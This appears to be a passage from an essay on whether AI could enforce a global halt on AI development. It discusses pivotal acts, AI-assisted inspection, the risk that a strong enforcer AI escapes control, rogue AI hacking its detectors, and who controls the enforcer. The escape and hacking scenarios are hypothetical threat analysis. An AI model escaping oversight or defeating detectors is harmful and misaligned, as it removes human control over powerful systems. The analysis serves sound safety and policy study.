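Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a single intervention strong enough to prevent everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) expects that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. He argues that restraint by all the powerful actors would only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. His usual example of a pivotal act is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He does not recommend this and uses it only as a slight overestimate of the power required. Destroying every chip factory would not qualify as a pivotal act,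 because a generation later companies would have rebuilt the factories or better algorithms would have made the old chips sufficient.

### What AI could do for a halt

AI could also strengthen a halt in less drastic ways, such as by improving monitoring. Human inspectors cannot read the activity logs of 20 million chips, but AI systems could continuously compare each data centre's declared work with its power use and network traffic. This would counter covert programmes, although it would not find a cluster that sends no data to anyone. It would help most as smaller clusters became dangerous and inspectors had more owners to watch.

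AI could also help governments judge suspicious evidence, which matters because a halt can fail if they hesitate to act or respond to a false alarm. Two rival governments could give the same customs records, satellite images and staff movements to AI systems that each had tested for itself, and see whether the conclusions matched. If this cut the chance of a serious false alarm from 5% to 1% a year, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 years would fall from 64% to 18%. A government that preferred not to act could still ignore the result.

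Carlsmith sees the risk of inspections revealing secrets as a major obstacle to any agreement that lets some development continue. To judge whether a new system is safe, inspectors may need to see the developer's best algorithms, and each government would expect the other to pass them to a secret programme. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted verification might help. For example, an AI inspector could study the algorithms inside a sealed facility and report only whether the developer had followed the rules, after which both sides would erase it. Each side would first have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

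Finally, AI could defend the halt by protecting model weights from thieves and the halt's monitoring equipment from hackers. A leader with a large enough military advantage could even stop a rival from making chips. But the same defensive technology would help violators. Carlsmith points out that the threat of sabotage deters countries only while they cannot protect their AI projects, so better defences would weaken one of the main ways to punish a violation.

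Better algorithms are the hardest thing for an AI enforcer to prevent, because people can think of them without using a monitored chip. Carlsmith warns that being highly confident that nobody was secretly working on algorithms would require surveillance that would quickly become "extremely scary", even if AI helped to protect people's privacy. He thinks it would be much scarier than surveillance of chips.

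### Would the enforcer be as dangerous as what it prevents?

An AI strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt may be the kind of system the halt is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky argues that "there are no pivotal weak acts." If a harmless AI could stop every dangerous project, he reasons, people could probably do it already without AI. They cannot, because the other developers are about as capable as they are and do not want to stop. The leader therefore needs a system that can do what people could not work out for themselves, and only good design keeps such a system safe. Yudkowsky also doubts that developers can train a system to have only the useful abilities, since one that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

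Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar objection to Goertzel's proposal. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, they argued that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thinks the two tasks are very different, because the really hard problem is preserving an AI's goals while it radically rewrites itself, and the Nanny would not rewrite itself. But this addresses only one way the Nanny could fail, and Goertzel concedes that it might misunderstand its goals from the start. He would tell it to take seriously any thoughtful human who believed it had done so, but admits that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

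Another reply is that the leader doesn't need to use AI to force everyone else to stop. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a company planning to shut down its rivals by force would frighten them into racing harder, and would have to hire people willing to attack other companies. He says it could instead show influential outsiders dangerous capabilities as these emerge, so that governments could regulate AI. Critch thinks that humanity should have ways to disable a runaway AI's hardware, but that AI developers should not build them.

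His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), describes how states and companies could build such a system in pieces. They would make the internet much more secure and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down machines running rogue AI. Yudkowsky responded by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. Another reader asked what would happen if a system in the United States located a rogue AI in China. A third argued that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a clever AI could probably hack it.

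How strong the enforcer must be depends largely on how much resistance it meets. A reader of Critch's first post suggested that a plan with more political ability behind it needs less technical ability. If the United States and China both want a halt, AI mainly has to help with inspections, and specialised systems may be enough, such as ones that read satellite images or check chip records. Yudkowsky's objection that people could already do whatever a weak AI can do is less convincing here, because people can't read the logs of every chip in the world every hour. But if a leader imposes a halt on an unwilling nuclear power, its AI has to defeat that country's armed forces and hackers, and Yudkowsky's objection applies in full.

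A weak enforcer also becomes weaker relative to those it watches. Suppose a hidden project would need 1,000 times more training compute than it has to match the enforcer. If g is 3, better algorithms would close that gap in 6.3 years, or in 25 years if research slows to a quarter of its normal speed. The enforcer would still have many more chips, which might keep it ahead for longer. The leader could also keep improving the enforcer, but would then be developing AI while forbidding everyone else to do so.

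Whether a strong AI enforcer is worth the risk depends on how likely the halt is to fail without it. Suppose the halt has a 5% chance of breaking down each year without the enforcer and a 1% chance with it, and half of all breakdowns end in catastrophe. Over 20 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 32% without the enforcer and 9% with it, as long as the enforcer stays under control. If it might escape control and cause a catastrophe, using it reduces the total risk only when the chance of that is below about 25%. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless would put that chance far higher. If the enforcer did escape, it would also probably do so early, whereas a halt usually lasts some years before it breaks down.

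### Who would control the enforcer?

Even an enforcer that worked perfectly would give someone enormous power. This is the downside of a halt that worries Carlsmith most, though he does not think every halt has it. A national regulator can approve or forbid a technology without owning any of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them. There is no such neutral body between rival countries, so whoever decides when AI development may continue is likely to also control the most advanced AI. Carlsmith is especially worried about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforces the halt through AI-powered military dominance.

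Bostrom saw the same danger in singletons. When one state adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and better ideas can reach it from abroad. If a singleton goes bad, all of civilisation goes bad with it, and none of these remedies is available. He suggested that a good singleton might reduce this risk by preserving different societies within itself. For a halt, that could mean an enforcer with power over large training runs but none over taxes, elections or ordinary crime. Such a limit would be hard to keep, because an AI that can search the world's computers for forbidden training can also search them for dissidents.

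Developing AI without a halt could also concentrate power in one company or government. Carlsmith accepts that a halt might leave more time to build checks and balances, and that countries unconvinced by the alignment problem might join one to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. These are good reasons for a temporary halt under shared control, but much weaker reasons for a permanent halt under a single country, which would already have the supremacy the others feared.

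### A halt that nobody could lift

A permanent halt would also continue after the reason for it was gone. Bostrom, whose model usually favours only a short delay, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. By that reasoning, a permanent halt is a terrible choice for people now alive, because all of them would eventually die of ordinary causes even if researchers solved alignment.

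Mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), finds such arguments for rapid development abhorrent in present circumstances. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's assumed death rate, 2.5% a year, is much too high. He also notes that people would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives if the model captured what they want, and they clearly are not. These criticisms support a longer halt but not an endless one, and Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

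A halt could accidentally become permanent if its conditions for ending were too strict. In Gan's scenario, the final model without new safety measures carries about 57 times the permitted monthly risk. Bringing it within the limit takes at least 17 months, even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the same work would take about 14 years, and if it achieved nothing, the halt would never end. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because waiting also has risks. He prefers rules that apply afresh at each new level of capability and that regulators can adjust if secret projects are catching up.

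He also suggests sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers on a set date, and dividing oversight among several independent bodies. A sunset clause guards against a permanent halt, but it creates the kind of deadline that New START did not survive. The alternative is a review date on which the halt continues unless its members vote to lift it. The voting rule then matters a great deal. Suppose five bodies judge independently, and each has a 10% chance of voting to lift the halt when it is still needed and an 80% chance when it is not:

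| Votes required to lift the halt | Chance of lifting it too early, per review | Chance of lifting it when it is no longer needed, per review |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | Over 99% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three votes out of five seems a good compromise, though the chance of ending the halt too early would still be about 8% over ten reviews. Real governments would not judge independently, and allies might vote together whatever the evidence. The vote would also have little effect if the enforcer obeyed only one country. The members could therefore split the cryptographic key that the enforcer needs to run, so that the enforcer could run only while at least three of the five supplied their parts. But any three could then shut it down by withholding their parts, and the halt would again last only as long as successive governments wanted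 to keep it.
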